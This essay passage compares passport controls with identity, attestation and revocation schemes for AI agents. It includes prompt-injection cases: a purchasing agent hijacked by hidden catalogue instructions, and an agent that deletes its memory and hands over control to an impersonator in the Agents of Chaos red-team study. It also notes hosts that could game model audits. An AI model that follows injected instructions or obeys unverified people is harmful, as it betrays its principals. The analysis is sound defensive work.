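The error rates in the last two rows are close to those of the Sydney passport officers in the face-to-face test. However, the officers were tested with look-alikes, while most of the models in Bruckner's comparisons were unrelated.

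Bruckner's error rates also come from comparing two halves of the same collection of answers, which is easier than comparing answers from different hosts. In 10 of 34 cases, two hosts that claimed to run the same model differed by more than different models normally do. Either some hosts were running something else, or the test reacts to harmless differences. If it does react to them, a tester should expect a false alarm rate above 7.3%. The method also excludes models whose hidden reasoning cannot be switched off, including some flagship models.

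### Testing the purchasing agent

The glove supplier could not realistically send the hospital's purchasing agent 200 questions about mathematics and code. Even if the agent answered them, its instructions would affect the results. Mei and colleagues tested a host that openly adds its own instructions to every request, and flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The hospital or its vendor is better placed to run this test because it can query the model service directly.

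Behavioural tests recognise a kind of model, so they can't tell one copy of the purchasing agent from another.

Behavioural tests can also reveal what an operator would prefer to keep private. Bruckner found that a flagship model sold under its owner's brand gave answers indistinguishable from those of an openly available Qwen model.

In a behavioural test, a legitimate update may look like a substitution, so the tester has to record a new reference after each update. A small update may also go unnoticed, because closely related releases are the hardest to tell apart.

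A dishonest host could learn to recognise published test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Bruckner suggests rewording everyday questions for each audit to make this harder. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass covers only the answers the tester sampled.

### A recognised agent can still be misled

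As the case of the hijacked agent showed, a credential can stay accurate while its holder works for an attacker. Keys and attestation do not change this. A supplier could check both at 10:00, and the agent could still read hidden instructions in another company's catalogue at 10:01 and order 40,000 gloves for the attacker at 10:02.

In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, checks on identity and configuration made no real difference to attacks that hid instructions in data. The choice of model mattered far more. Agents built on two of the models never resisted these attacks, while those built on another resisted 93% of the time. The models were small or old, so current ones may well do better, but the checks would help them no more than they helped these.

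One reply is to check more often. In the simulation, the configuration check ran only when a request first arrived, and did not cover agents that the request reached later. Repeated checks would catch an attacker who replaced the model or a tool at 10:01. They would not detect the attack through the catalogue, because it leaves the model, instructions, tools and key unchanged between 10:00 and 10:02. Detecting that attack would require a check that measures something it changes.

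Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to do this in *AgentDID* by examining an agent's state at the time of the interaction. After the agent signs a fresh challenge, the verifier gives it a short task that requires particular tools. The two sides can also compare hashes of their conversation so far, which shows whether the agent has lost track of it after a fault or a reset. But the supplier can hash only what it has seen, which does not include the other company's catalogue. A hijacked agent could also complete the short task correctly before placing the attacker's order.

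Another approach is to attest what the agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, which checks whether the observed actions of agents on supercomputers fit constraints derived from the job they are authorised to do. A similar system at the hospital could detect that nobody had asked for 40,000 gloves, but it would probably miss an order for the right number at a slightly inflated price.

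Another response is to limit each action so that a misled agent can do less harm. Nguyen and Husain added rules that a program enforced whenever an agent read or wrote data. One rule barred agents from changing another organisation's records, and raised the share of such attempts that failed from 16% to 71%. Another barred repeated transactions, and raised the share stopped from 15% to 75%. Ganesan proposes that a person approve high-risk actions one at a time, with a signature that covers only that action. He acknowledges that people who receive many such requests may start approving them without reading.

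The objection therefore shows that recognising an agent doesn't make it safe to deal with. Recognition is still useful, because most of these limits depend on it. A supplier can't apply the hospital's £10,000 limit until it knows the order comes from the hospital's agent.

### The nearest counterparts to description, photograph and chip

Of the three methods, attestation is most like a photograph, because the verifier compares what is present now with a record that somebody approved earlier. But a photograph matches only one traveller, apart from look-alikes, while attestation matches every copy of an agent. A hardware key singles out one holder but, like a passport chip, does not show who or what is using it. Recognising an agent the way a photograph recognises a traveller therefore requires both a key to pick out the individual and attestation to show what it is running.

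| Passport feature | Nearest agent counterpart | What the counterpart picks out | How an impostor gets past it | After a legitimate update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | Agent card | A kind of agent, if the operator is truthful | Presents a copy of the card | The operator rewrites the card |
| Photograph | Attestation of model, instructions and tools | A kind of agent, exactly | Runs a genuine copy, or falsifies the report | Verifiers need a new approved value |
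| Photograph, compared by an officer who makes mistakes | Behavioural test | A kind of model, with some errors | Uses a closely related model, or replaces few answers | The tester records a new reference |
| Chip that signs a challenge | Key held in secure hardware | An individual key holder | Gets the hardware to sign for another program | The key usually stays valid, even if behaviour changes |

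## Who issues credentials and why strangers accept them

A hardware key can show the glove supplier that the same agent has come back, but not that the agent works for a hospital. Somebody has to vouch for that, and the supplier has to decide whether to believe them.

Anyone can technically issue a credential. The dishonest wholesaler could set up a "Global Agent Passport Authority", generate a pair of keys and sign a statement that its own agent buys gloves for the hospital. The signature would pass every mathematical check, but the supplier should still reject the credential because it has no reason to trust the issuer.

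An issuer is useful to a verifier if it knows the relevant facts about the holder and has something to lose by getting them wrong. It is more useful still if it will make good the verifier's losses. Suppose the supplier sells gloves that cost it £8,000 for £9,400. It gains £1,400 if the credential is true and loses £8,000 if it is false and nobody pays. If *p* is the probability that the credential is false, accepting the order pays on average when

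(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > *p* × 8,000,

which means when *p* is below about 15%. If the issuer covers three-quarters of any loss, the supplier risks only £2,000 and can tolerate a *p* of up to about 41%. The guarantee is worthless if the issuer has no money or is beyond the reach of the courts.

A state normally has to take back its own nationals, so a country that admits a traveller on a foreign passport knows where it can send them if they overstay.

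### How issuing narrowed to national governments

In the United States, state governors, mayors and notaries issued passports until 1856, when Congress gave the State Department sole authority to issue them. A border officer in Europe could hardly have known whether to trust an American notary, but the federal government had diplomats abroad who could vouch for its passports.

Most people could travel without a passport until the First World War, when governments introduced passport controls as an emergency measure and then kept them. *People, Paper and Power* (Soomro, 2023) cites the historian John Torpey's view that passports let states "monopolize legitimate means of movement", but argues that his account neglects the world outside Europe and America, and that the new system ranked people's freedom to move by their national origin. A passport ties its holder to the issuer's standing, so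 an honest traveller from a distrusted country may face more obstacles than a dishonest one from a trusted country. An honest AI agent whose credentials come from an obscure issuer could have the same problem.

### The conferences of 1920 and 1926

The League of Nations held a conference on passports in Paris in October 1920. Some people hoped it would abolish passports. According to Turack's *Freedom of Movement and the International Regime of Passports* (1968), the 22 governments represented concluded within a week that they could not restore the pre-war system, and recommended a standard booklet instead.

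The model passport had 32 pages in at least two languages, one of them French. The country's name and coat of arms went on the cover, a description of the bearer on the second page and a stamped photograph on the third. The passport measured 15.5 by 10.5 centimetres, according to the magazine UN Today. The conference wanted every country to use it by July 1921.

The League could recommend the booklet but not require it. Its secretary-general wrote to governments in November 1920 and had to write again in May and October 1921 to get replies. Still, when the League surveyed governments before its next passport conference, 27 of the 41 states that answered had adopted the booklet or were about to.

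That conference met in Geneva in May 1926, with 38 governments represented. It again decided against abolishing passports. It recommended that they be valid for at least two years, preferably five, and that officials not insert extra pages. The Hungarian delegation proposed discussing what passports were for and considering a common code of rules, but the conference did not approve the proposal. Governments had therefore agreed on what a passport should look like without agreeing on its purpose. Designers of agent credentials could easily do the same, because agreeing on the fields in a file is simpler than agreeing on what an issuer promises by signing it.

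### From printed lines to signed chips

After the Second World War, the United Nations and its agencies took over work on passports. One of these agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), published its first standard for machine-readable passports in 1980. These passports have two lines of 44 characters at the foot of the photograph page that scanners in any country can read.

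The lines include check digits. A birth date of 12 August 1974 appears as 740812. The scanner multiplies the six digits by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1 and adds the results, which gives 122. The check digit is the last digit of the total, 2. If the scanner misreads the date as 740813, the total is 123, and its last digit doesn't match the printed check digit. Check digits catch misreadings but not fraud, because a forger can do the same sum.

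The signature on an electronic passport's chip guards against fraud because only the issuing state can make it. ICAO describes a chain with two pairs of keys.

1. The state creates a root key pair, and publishes the public key in a root certificate.
2. It uses the root private key to sign a certificate for a second key pair, the document signer.
3. It uses the document signer's private key to sign the data on each passport's chip.
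4. A border terminal that runs the check compares the chip's signature with the document signer's certificate, and that certificate with the state's root certificate.

If both comparisons succeed, the data came from that state and nobody has changed it since.

The second key pair limits the harm from a theft. States generally use a root key for three to five years, according to ICAO, but good practice is to replace a document signer after three months or 100,000 passports, whichever comes first. If a thief steals a document signer's private key, the state can revoke that signer's certificate without casting doubt on every passport the state has issued. States must publish a list of revoked certificates every 90 days, even if they have revoked none, so that other states know their information is current.

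### How states exchange root certificates

The chain ends at the state's root certificate. No world authority confirms that a certificate belongs to France or Japan, so a border agency has to get a genuine copy some other way.

States often exchange root certificates directly. If 140 issuers all did this, they would need 9,730 exchanges (140 × 139 ÷ 2) and would have to repeat them whenever the certificates changed. ICAO therefore set up a shared directory in 2007. ICAO (2026) counted 110 fee-paying participants in June 2026, although more than 140 states and other bodies issue electronic passports.

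A state that has collected other states' root certificates can also sign the whole collection and publish it as a master list. A border agency that finds the same certificate on several lists can be more confident that it is genuine. The master list that ICAO issued in September 2026 contained 597 certificates, which members had sent through diplomatic channels. ICAO says that states using the list should set their own policies on which certificates to trust.

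If a state doesn't share its certificates, foreign terminals may be unable to check its citizens' genuine passports. According to Biometric Update's *Nigeria achieves full ICAO PKD integration for its biometric passport*, Nigeria recently completed its connection to the directory, partly to address authentication problems some of its passport holders had faced.

A hospital could copy this chain exactly, keeping a root key in a safe and using a second key to sign its agents' credentials. The supplier would still need a trustworthy copy of the hospital's root certificate. States can deliver their root certificates through embassies and a UN agency, but two companies whose agents have just met have no such channel.

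### Nansen passports

When only states vouch for travellers, anyone without a state's backing is left out. In 1921 the Soviet government took away the citizenship of Russians living abroad, including about 800,000 refugees from the civil war. Fridtjof Nansen, a Norwegian polar explorer and the League of Nations' High Commissioner for Refugees, called a conference in Geneva in July 1922, where governments agreed on a certificate of identity for the refugees.

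Nansen passports were refugee certificates that existed from 1922 to 1938. The country where a refugee lived usually issued the certificate, following a common model. Governments extended the scheme to Armenians in 1924 and later to Assyrians and others. About 450,000 people received the passports, and more than 50 governments eventually honoured them.

Other people had lost their nationality as borders moved. In 1927 another League conference recommended an "Identity and Travelling Document" for them. Turack describes a booklet like the ordinary passport, but with a black line across one corner and a note that the holder could not obtain a national passport. The issuing government did not have to protect the holder abroad, and could strike out the clause that allowed the holder to return. A country that admitted someone whose document lacked that clause might have had nowhere to send them.

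Thirty governments replied when the League asked what they had done about the recommendation. All but Latvia recognised the document, but only 15 issued it or were about to. Most of the others used a similar document of their own or saw no need for one.

### Are self-hosted agents stateless?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run it. A trader who runs an agent on such a model at home needs no account with a model developer. Reid and colleagues point out that commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer. A platform also has no incentive to vouch for agents it does not control.

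A self-hosted agent is in a similar position to the Russian refugees, since its usual issuer is missing and other issuers have little reason to step in. But a refugee was a particular person whom an official could photograph and question, while an agent may have a thousand copies within hours, and its operator can change any of them. The refugees also hadn't chosen to lose their issuer, whereas an operator chooses to host an agent and can usually vouch for it. Refusal mostly inconveniences the person behind an agent, but it could trap a refugee in a country where they couldn't work.

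The refugee is therefore better compared to a small trader whom the supplier has never heard of. The trader's bank or local chamber of commerce could check who they are and sign a credential in a common format, much as the refugee's country of residence did. The issuers of the 1927 document made clear what they were not promising, and a bank could do the same by certifying the trader's name and address while stating that it has not examined the agent and will not pay for its mistakes.

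An agent abandoned by its owner is closer to a stateless person. No one can say what it is for or pay its debts, so a supplier has little reason to accept a credential for it from any issuer.

### Who could vouch for the hospital's agent

The hospital knows most about its agent's task and spending limit, and could certify the agent, as in Nguyen and Husain's scheme. This works between partners that have already exchanged keys, but a supplier that doesn't know the hospital would have only the hospital's own word to rely on.

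The model's developer may be better known, and it could confirm that a request went to a particular model on its own servers. But it can't confirm that the hospital's finance director approved £10,000 for gloves, and it has no contact with anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

The supplier could use a registry of legal entities to confirm the hospital's identity. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which the world's financial regulators set up in 2014, oversees a system of 20-character codes for organisations, called Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs). Accredited issuers check an organisation against official records before giving it a code. Since 2022 GLEIF has also supported a signed digital version, the verifiable LEI. GLEIF authorises issuers, the issuers sign credentials for organisations, and an organisation can then sign credentials for people who represent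 it.

The hospital could add its purchasing agent to the end of such a chain. The supplier would then need only GLEIF's root key instead of a separate key from every hospital. It would learn that the hospital legally exists and vouches for the agent, but not whether the agent behaves well. Private individuals who are not in business can't get a code.

Governments already keep the company registers and issue the identity documents that many other issuers rely on. They could certify an agent's principal directly, although a supplier abroad would still have to decide which governments to trust. NIST's project on agent identity does not yet provide a public issuer.

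According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. Some customers of two large banks can authorise an AI agent to complete a purchase, and the shop and both banks involved in the payment can recognise that an agent made it. The shop does not have to know the customer or the agent, because it already deals with the card network. This is good evidence that strangers will accept an agent's credential when they have a reason to trust its issuer, but it covers only card payments, not other permissions such as the right to read a patient's records.

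### What decentralised identifiers do

Many designers want agents to have identities that no single company controls. A decentralised identifier (DID) is an identifier that its owner can create without applying to a central registry. Designers usually combine DIDs with verifiable credentials, the W3C format for signed claims. AgentDID, a system built by Xu and colleagues, uses both.

1. The agent's controller, for example the hospital, generates a key pair and registers a DID on a blockchain, together with a document that contains the public key.
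2. An issuer checks some claims about the agent and signs them as a verifiable credential.
3. When the agent contacts a supplier, the supplier sends a fresh challenge. The agent signs the challenge and the credential together.
4. The supplier looks up the agent's public key to check the agent's signature, and uses the issuer's public key to check the credential.

Xu and colleagues call their system "trustless", but their security model assumes that the issuer does its job correctly. If the wholesaler's invented passport authority signs the credential in the second step, the other three steps will still work. Decentralised identifiers remove the need to ask a company for a name, but they give the supplier no reason to believe what an issuer has said about the agent with that name.

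The table compares the proposals as they stood in late 2026.

| Proposal | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying company | The agent's task and limits | Whether the company is honest, or exists | Usable between partners that have exchanged keys |
| Model developer or platform | Which model or account is in use | What the principal has authorised | Platforms can issue credentials to their own agents |
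| GLEIF | Which legal entity stands behind a key | How the agent behaves | Working credentials for organisations and their representatives |
| DIDs with verifiable credentials | That the agent holds a key and an issuer signed the claims | Whether to trust the issuer | Mature standards, no widely trusted issuer |
| Governments | The legal identity of a person or company | How the agent behaves, and whether foreigners trust the issuer | No widely trusted public issuer for agents |

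Combining a GLEIF credential for the hospital with the hospital's credential for its agent seems the most practical choice for trade between companies, because each issuer would vouch only for what it knows.

### The comparison with Let's Encrypt

Reid and colleagues conclude that the technical standards for agent credentials are ready but that "no widely trusted issuer exists". They compare the situation with the web before Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that automatically gives websites free certificates for encrypted connections. It helped make such connections nearly universal. They think a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise something similar for agents, but wrote in August 2026 that no such body had taken on the task.

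Issuing credentials to agents is a little harder than the comparison with Let's Encrypt makes it look. Let's Encrypt checks that whoever asks for a certificate controls the web address it names. A program can test this in seconds by asking the applicant to place a particular file on the site. Let's Encrypt does not check who the applicant is, so a fraudster with a web address can get a certificate too. An equivalent for agents could easily confirm that an agent's key belongs to the operator of a hospital's website, but confirming that the operator is a hospital takes much more work, and a machine can't do all of it.

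Let's Encrypt also benefited from the small number of browser makers. Once they accepted its certificates, almost every web user did too, and browser warnings about unencrypted sites pushed site owners to get certificates. Glove suppliers have no common gatekeeper like this. Large marketplaces and card networks come closest, since they can require credentials from everyone who trades through them.

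### One party posing as many

An issuer that gives out identities too freely also allows Sybil attacks, in which one party obtains many identities and poses as many independent parties. The computer scientist John Douceur described this attack in 2002.

Suppose that 40 genuine buyers have given the dishonest wholesaler an average rating of 2 out of 5. The wholesaler registers 200 agents, and each of them gives it a 5. Its average rises to

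(40 × 2 + 200 × 5) ÷ 240 = 4.5.

The attack can be very cheap, as with the fake ratings on the blockchain system ERC-8004, and all 200 agents would be able to sign a challenge correctly.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind them. That is an average of about 88 agents for each known principal. Reid and colleagues treat this as some evidence of fabricated identities. It certainly shows that the number of agents on a network is a poor guide to the number of people. But a principal may have good reasons to run 88 agents, just as a hospital may have good reasons to run 50. Doing so becomes an attack when the agents pretend to be independent, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell how many did.

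The obvious remedy is to tie every agent to its principal and count principals. The rating system could then identify the 200 agents that gave favorable ratings as the wholesaler's and ignore them. Even if it counted them as one buyer, the average rating would be only (80 + 5) ÷ 41, or about 2.1.

This works only if new principals are harder to create than new agents. Reid and colleagues suggest a limit of one root credential per person. They note that existing ways of enforcing such a limit are hard to scale and usually depend on official documents, or on phone numbers and bank cards obtained with them. A decentralised system may therefore end up relying on governments to prevent Sybil attacks. Registering companies isn't enough, because one person can own ten of them, so the issuer would also have to identify the owners.

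Reid and colleagues also suggest looking for clusters of accounts that behave alike, as online marketplaces do to find fake reviews. This method needs no cooperation from the principal, but genuine agents may also behave alike if they run the same software.

### Issuers that will not cooperate

*Cooperation Is Not a Safety Property*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), disputes the assumption, shared by most of these proposals, that issuers will cooperate. Signed agent cards, registries of decentralised identifiers and schemes run by model providers all need a willing issuer. The paper describes four cases in which the assumption fails.

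- An open-source model has no provider to issue anything.
- Some AI laboratories cooperate only partly, and vary in how much they disclose.
- A hostile provider may want to prevent anyone from tracing its agents.
- Some providers are in countries that a regulator cannot reach.

The position is that holding people liable, auditing agents and deterring misuse all depend on identity, so they will fail when they matter most. Under this position, researchers should make resistance to hostile parties a basic requirement of identity systems.

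A verifier could refuse agents without an acceptable credential, in line with the advice of Reid and colleagues to distrust strangers by default. The glove supplier would then lose some honest customers, such as the small trader with a self-hosted agent.

An open-source model may have no provider, but a hospital that runs one can still sign for its own agent, and GLEIF can vouch for the hospital. The lack of a provider therefore matters much less for a scheme that identifies the agent's principal than for one in which the model's developer issues the credential.

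A third reply is that passports depend on cooperation too. A government can give its own spy a genuine passport in a false name, and every signature in the chain will be valid. Other states limit this risk by choosing which governments to trust, requiring visas and keeping their own records of suspects. Suppliers could likewise stop accepting credentials from an issuer that has vouched for too many fraudsters.

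These replies work well for a supplier that can check agents before dealing with them, but not for an investigator. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network doesn't request access, so the hospital has no chance to refuse it. If its operator used an open-weight model on rented machines abroad, there may be no issuer to ask and no credential to examine. Behavioural tests might identify the model without anyone's cooperation, but not who was running it. Attackers are also the people least likely to want a credential, so the position paper is right about tracing and deterring them.

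### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

All these schemes, including passports, also assume that only the issuer can produce its signature. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, while testing AI models it had not yet released, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that secure online communication. The flaws lie in the mathematics of those methods, so correcting one company's software would not remove them.

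The joint statement does not name the affected algorithms or describe how to exploit them, so readers cannot tell whether they include those used to sign passports or agent credentials. The two companies say that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

American security agencies had referred to the discoveries three days earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to quantum-resistant methods.

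The announcement gives the supplier no reason to reject a signed credential today, but it does give issuers a reason to make sure they can change algorithms. Anyone who broke the algorithm behind a root key could sign false credentials in the issuer's name, and a verifier could not tell them from real ones. Replacing the signatures on passports would be slow, because a passport may last ten years and the holder keeps the chip. An agent's credential may last only a few hours, so its issuer could start using a new algorithm the same day if verifiers already had software that could check it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner.

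## What gets checked at borders and at agent interfaces

A valid signature protects the glove supplier only if the supplier's software checks it. A credential is verifiable if a third party could check it, and verified once somebody at the checkpoint has done so. An electronic passport is verifiable almost anywhere, but an officer who glances at the printed page and lets the traveller through has verified very little.

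A full check of the purchasing agent's credential would confirm that a recognised issuer signed it, that it has not expired or been cancelled, and that the agent presenting it is its rightful holder. Many checkpoints do only part of this.

### How railways outran passport control

In the early nineteenth century most European states expected travellers to carry passports, and officials could inspect them while people still arrived by coach. At one minute per inspection, one officer can clear a coach of ten passengers in ten minutes, but four officers would need an hour and forty minutes to clear a train of 400. The train might also reach another frontier the same day.

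As the railways spread, governments found passport laws hard to enforce and mostly relaxed them. For about thirty years before 1914, people could cross most borders within Europe without a passport, though Russia and the Ottoman Empire still demanded one. Liberal governments probably also relaxed the laws because they wanted workers to move freely, and the North German Confederation dropped its passport requirement by law in 1867.

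Heavy traffic still weakens border checks. Since April 2017, officers at the EU's external borders have had to check everyone, including EU citizens, against databases of wanted people and stolen documents. States may check selectively where full checks would delay traffic too much, though since April 2019 only at land and sea borders. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022), 13 states used this exception in the first six months. In 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic cut cross-border travel by about two-thirds, no state announced that it would use it. A separate rule lets the officer in charge of a crossing relax checks when an unforeseen event makes the wait excessive. States must report each year on how they use that rule, but about two-thirds sent the Commission no reports.

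Agent traffic could grow much faster than rail travel did, but machines can check signatures quickly. At the speed of Nguyen and Husain's simulation, one processor could check 400 requests, equivalent to a trainload of passengers, in 0.07 seconds. Checks involving real hardware signatures would take longer, but traffic volume alone is unlikely to overwhelm the checks.

The work that still needs people could repeat the railway problem. Suppose a marketplace receives 100,000 agent requests a day and 1% fail the check for innocent reasons, such as a software update the marketplace doesn't know about. If staff spend five minutes on each failure, the work takes about 83 hours a day, or about ten full-time employees. Managers would be tempted to let failed requests through.

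### Passport chips that nobody authenticated

The United States required electronic passports for years before its border officers could verify them. Since 2007, countries whose citizens may visit without a visa have had to issue passports with signed chips. In February 2018, senators Ron Wyden and Claire McCaskill complained in a letter to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the American border agency, that it could not check the signatures. Wyden's office noted that government auditors had reported the gap in 2010 (*Wyden, McCaskill Urge Customs and Border Protection to Turn On Anti-Forgery Features*, 2018).

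CBP had bought the equipment to read the chips, but according to the letter quoted in Techdirt's *US Border Officials Have Never Verified Chipped Passports, Despite Demanding Their Usage*, officers at many ports of entry had no software to authenticate the data they downloaded. A forger could therefore have put a customer's name and photograph on a chip with an invalid signature, and the officer's screen would have shown data that matched the traveller.

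A lack of foreign certificates does not fully explain the delay. The United States joined ICAO's shared directory in November 2007. Senators asked CBP for a plan to authenticate passports by January 2019. CBP began doing so in June 2022, about fifteen years after it started requiring the chips.

*Wyden Applauds CBP for Upgrading Borders Security*, a later release from the senator's office, reports that CBP had by then validated more than 3 million passports and could check those of every country in the visa-waiver programme except Andorra. The system had contributed to 12 arrests, or one for every 250,000 passports. That rate is low, but it does not measure how many forgers the check deterred or how many got through in the previous fifteen years.

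It is harder to tell how far other countries have closed the gap. According to ICAO (2025), 160 states report issuing electronic passports, but some of these passports do not fully meet the standard and may create a "false sense of security". The directory's 110 participants include the United Nations, the European Union and Hong Kong, so fewer than 110 states belong to it. A member may also download the keys and never use them, as the American case suggests. ICAO says on its page about the directory that a passport whose chip goes unchecked "has little advantage over a traditional, non-electronic passport", and in September 2026 it was still urging existing members to use the directory fully.

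Even when the chip signature is valid, the officer must still match the face to the photograph, and can make the errors that the Sydney experiments measured. Fingerprints could help, but the Commission found that only 13 European states checked them at external borders in 2022, and only on passports from 15 states. The Commission also notes that officers search databases for the document and its data, not for the person. A wanted man with a look-alike's passport could therefore pass every database search.

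### How states cancel a passport

When a traveller reports a passport stolen, only the country that issued it can add it to the database that Interpol, the international police organisation, has run since 2002. Officers in other countries can then search for its number in seconds. INTERPOL's *SLTD database (travel and identity documents)* gives a total of about 138 million records of lost, stolen, revoked and invalid documents. In 2023 officials searched it 3.6 billion times and got 232,423 matches, about one for every 15,500 searches. Some matches presumably came from owners travelling on passports they had reported lost and later found, since Interpol warns travellers not to do this.

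For years most countries barely used INTERPOL's database. In March 2014 two Iranian men flew to Kuala Lumpur on their own passports, then used stolen Austrian and Italian ones to board Malaysia Airlines flight 370, which disappeared with 239 people on board. INTERPOL (2014) confirmed that both passports had been in its database since their theft in Thailand in 2012 and 2013, and that no country had checked either one against it before the flight left. The men had no criminal records, according to a second statement from INTERPOL (2014), but the case showed how easily someone could still travel on a cancelled passport.

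In 2013, fewer than 20 of Interpol's 190 member countries systematically checked international travellers. *Airlines and governments share responsibility to stop stolen passports*, published by Interpol, gives the number as fewer than 10. The United States, Britain and the United Arab Emirates made about 60% of all searches. Roughly four in ten international passengers were not screened.

Automation has changed this more than appeals did. Mongolian officials searched Interpol's databases 182 times in 2023. After Mongolia connected its border systems to the databases, it made 3.1 million searches between January and 1 July 2025, and its matches rose from one to 22, according to Interpol slides. Officers no longer had to decide whether a traveller was worth a search. A supplier should likewise build the check into its ordering software, so no employee or agent has to remember to make it.

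### Why cancelling an agent's credential is harder

The owner of a stolen passport usually notices that it is gone. A thief who copies the purchasing agent's key leaves the original in place, so the hospital's agent keeps working, and the hospital may not learn of the theft until it receives a bill for gloves it never ordered.

The hospital then has no equivalent of Interpol to notify. Each issuer may publish its cancellations in its own place, and the supplier has to know where to look. An airline or border officer can seize a stolen passport, but a supplier that rejects a stolen credential cannot stop the thief from trying it with someone else.

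There may also be far more credentials to track. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million machine identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. At that ratio, a hospital with 2,000 staff would have 288,000 machine identities, most belonging to ordinary software.

An issuer can avoid some of this work by making credentials expire quickly. Suppose a thief copies the purchasing agent's credential and key at 10:20. If the credential is valid from 10:00 to 11:00, the thief has forty minutes to use it, whether or not anyone notices the theft. The thief could still place a £9,400 order every ten minutes, for a total of four orders worth £37,600. The supplier would probably not have shipped the gloves yet and could cancel the orders, but a thief who was copying patient records might well have finished by 11:00.

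If the credential lasts thirty days, a thief who steals it at a random moment has fifteen days on average to use it. The hospital can shorten this with a revocation list, a signed list of cancelled credentials that verifiers download. Suppose the hospital notices the theft after three days and takes an hour to update the list, which the supplier downloads once a day. The thief then has up to four days and one hour.

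| | One-hour credential | Thirty-day credential with a revocation list |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials issued per agent in thirty days | 720 | 1 |
| Average time left to a thief if nobody notices | 30 minutes | 15 days |
| Longest time left if the hospital notices after three days | One hour, since the credential has already expired | Four days and one hour |
| If the issuer's system fails | The agent stops within an hour | The agent continues, but verifiers may rely on an old list |

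The supplier could ask the issuer about each credential as it arrives instead of downloading a list. This removes the delay of up to a day, but the supplier then has to decide what to do when the issuer does not answer. Web browsers have often accepted a website's certificate when this happens, because refusing it would have cut users off from legitimate sites whenever the issuer's service failed. An attacker who could block the query could therefore get a browser to accept a cancelled certificate.

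In 2025, browser makers and certificate issuers agreed to cut the maximum lifetime of a website's certificate in stages, from 398 days to 47 days by 2029.

One-hour credentials suit the purchasing agent better than thirty-day ones because software can renew them automatically, whereas a traveller could hardly apply for a new passport every hour. But short expiry gives little protection if a thief also steals whatever the agent uses to renew its credential, because the thief can then keep renewing it. So the hospital still needs a way to cancel the right to renew.

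### The checkpoints agents meet now

Websites may check a visiting agent using Web Bot Auth, a method that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, has been developing. The hospital would publish its agent's public key at a standard address on its website. The agent would sign each web request and include a pointer to the key. The supplier's server would fetch the key and check that the signature was valid and had not expired. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. Companies such as Cloudflare, which filter traffic for many websites, can check the signatures for a small shop.

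A valid signature, like a certificate from Let's Encrypt, shows only that the sender controls a web address. The signature may cover only the name of the supplier's site and a period of validity, and not the order. In that case, someone who captured it could attach it to a different order until it expired, unless the supplier refused to accept the same signature twice.

A bigger weakness is that a dishonest agent can leave out the signature and imitate an ordinary browser, so the website has to treat it as a possible human customer. Border officers do not have this problem, because a traveller without a passport cannot pretend to be something that doesn't need one.

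Agents also face checks at tool servers, programs that give them access to resources such as databases, calendars and company records. Many agents connect to these servers through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server can require an access token, a string showing that someone has granted access. Otsuka and colleagues note that the protocol deliberately does not cover identity. Ganesan's figures on fixed keys suggest that many servers have even weaker protection.

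Payment networks such as Mastercard, with its Agent Pay service, come closest to a border post. The network can give the agent a substitute card number that works only within set limits. Because the customer's bank approves or declines each payment as it happens, it can cancel that number and stop the next purchase without waiting for every shop to download a list. This works for the hospital only if its agent pays by card. A supplier that sends an invoice and waits thirty days for payment has to make its own check.

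### Agents without an identity of their own

Most organisations could not yet pass a strict check. Otsuka and colleagues report that 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities and 45.6% use shared API keys. These figures appear to come from *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a survey of more than 900 executives and technical staff by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and APIs. Gravitee benefits if companies worry about agent security, and people who answer a security vendor's survey may not be typical. The two percentages also seem to come from different survey questions, so they are not shares of one total. Even if the true share with separate identities were twice as high, most organisations could not show a supplier which agent had sent an order.

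Developers often do not say whether their agents identify themselves as AI. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in 2026. For 21 of them, they found no documentation that the agent did this by default. Some of these agents may do so anyway, but a website owner could not count on it.

Agents can be just as careless about checking people. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, lasting memory and access to Discord, a chat service, and let about twenty researchers try to mislead them for two weeks. One researcher changed his Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that the account's ID number was wrong and refused his instructions. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where the agent accepted him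 as its owner and followed his instructions to delete its memory files and hand over administrative control.

The fixed ID number was available in both channels, so the agent could have verified the owner's identity each time, but it did so only once. This single case is weak evidence of how often agents make the mistake, but it shows why the check should not depend on the model's judgement. A simple program could have compared the ID number with the owner's before passing on any instruction.

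### Amazon and Perplexity

Whether a website can insist on such checks is partly a legal question. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose agent can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging among other things that it had disguised the agent's visits as ordinary browsing. In March 2026 a court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site.

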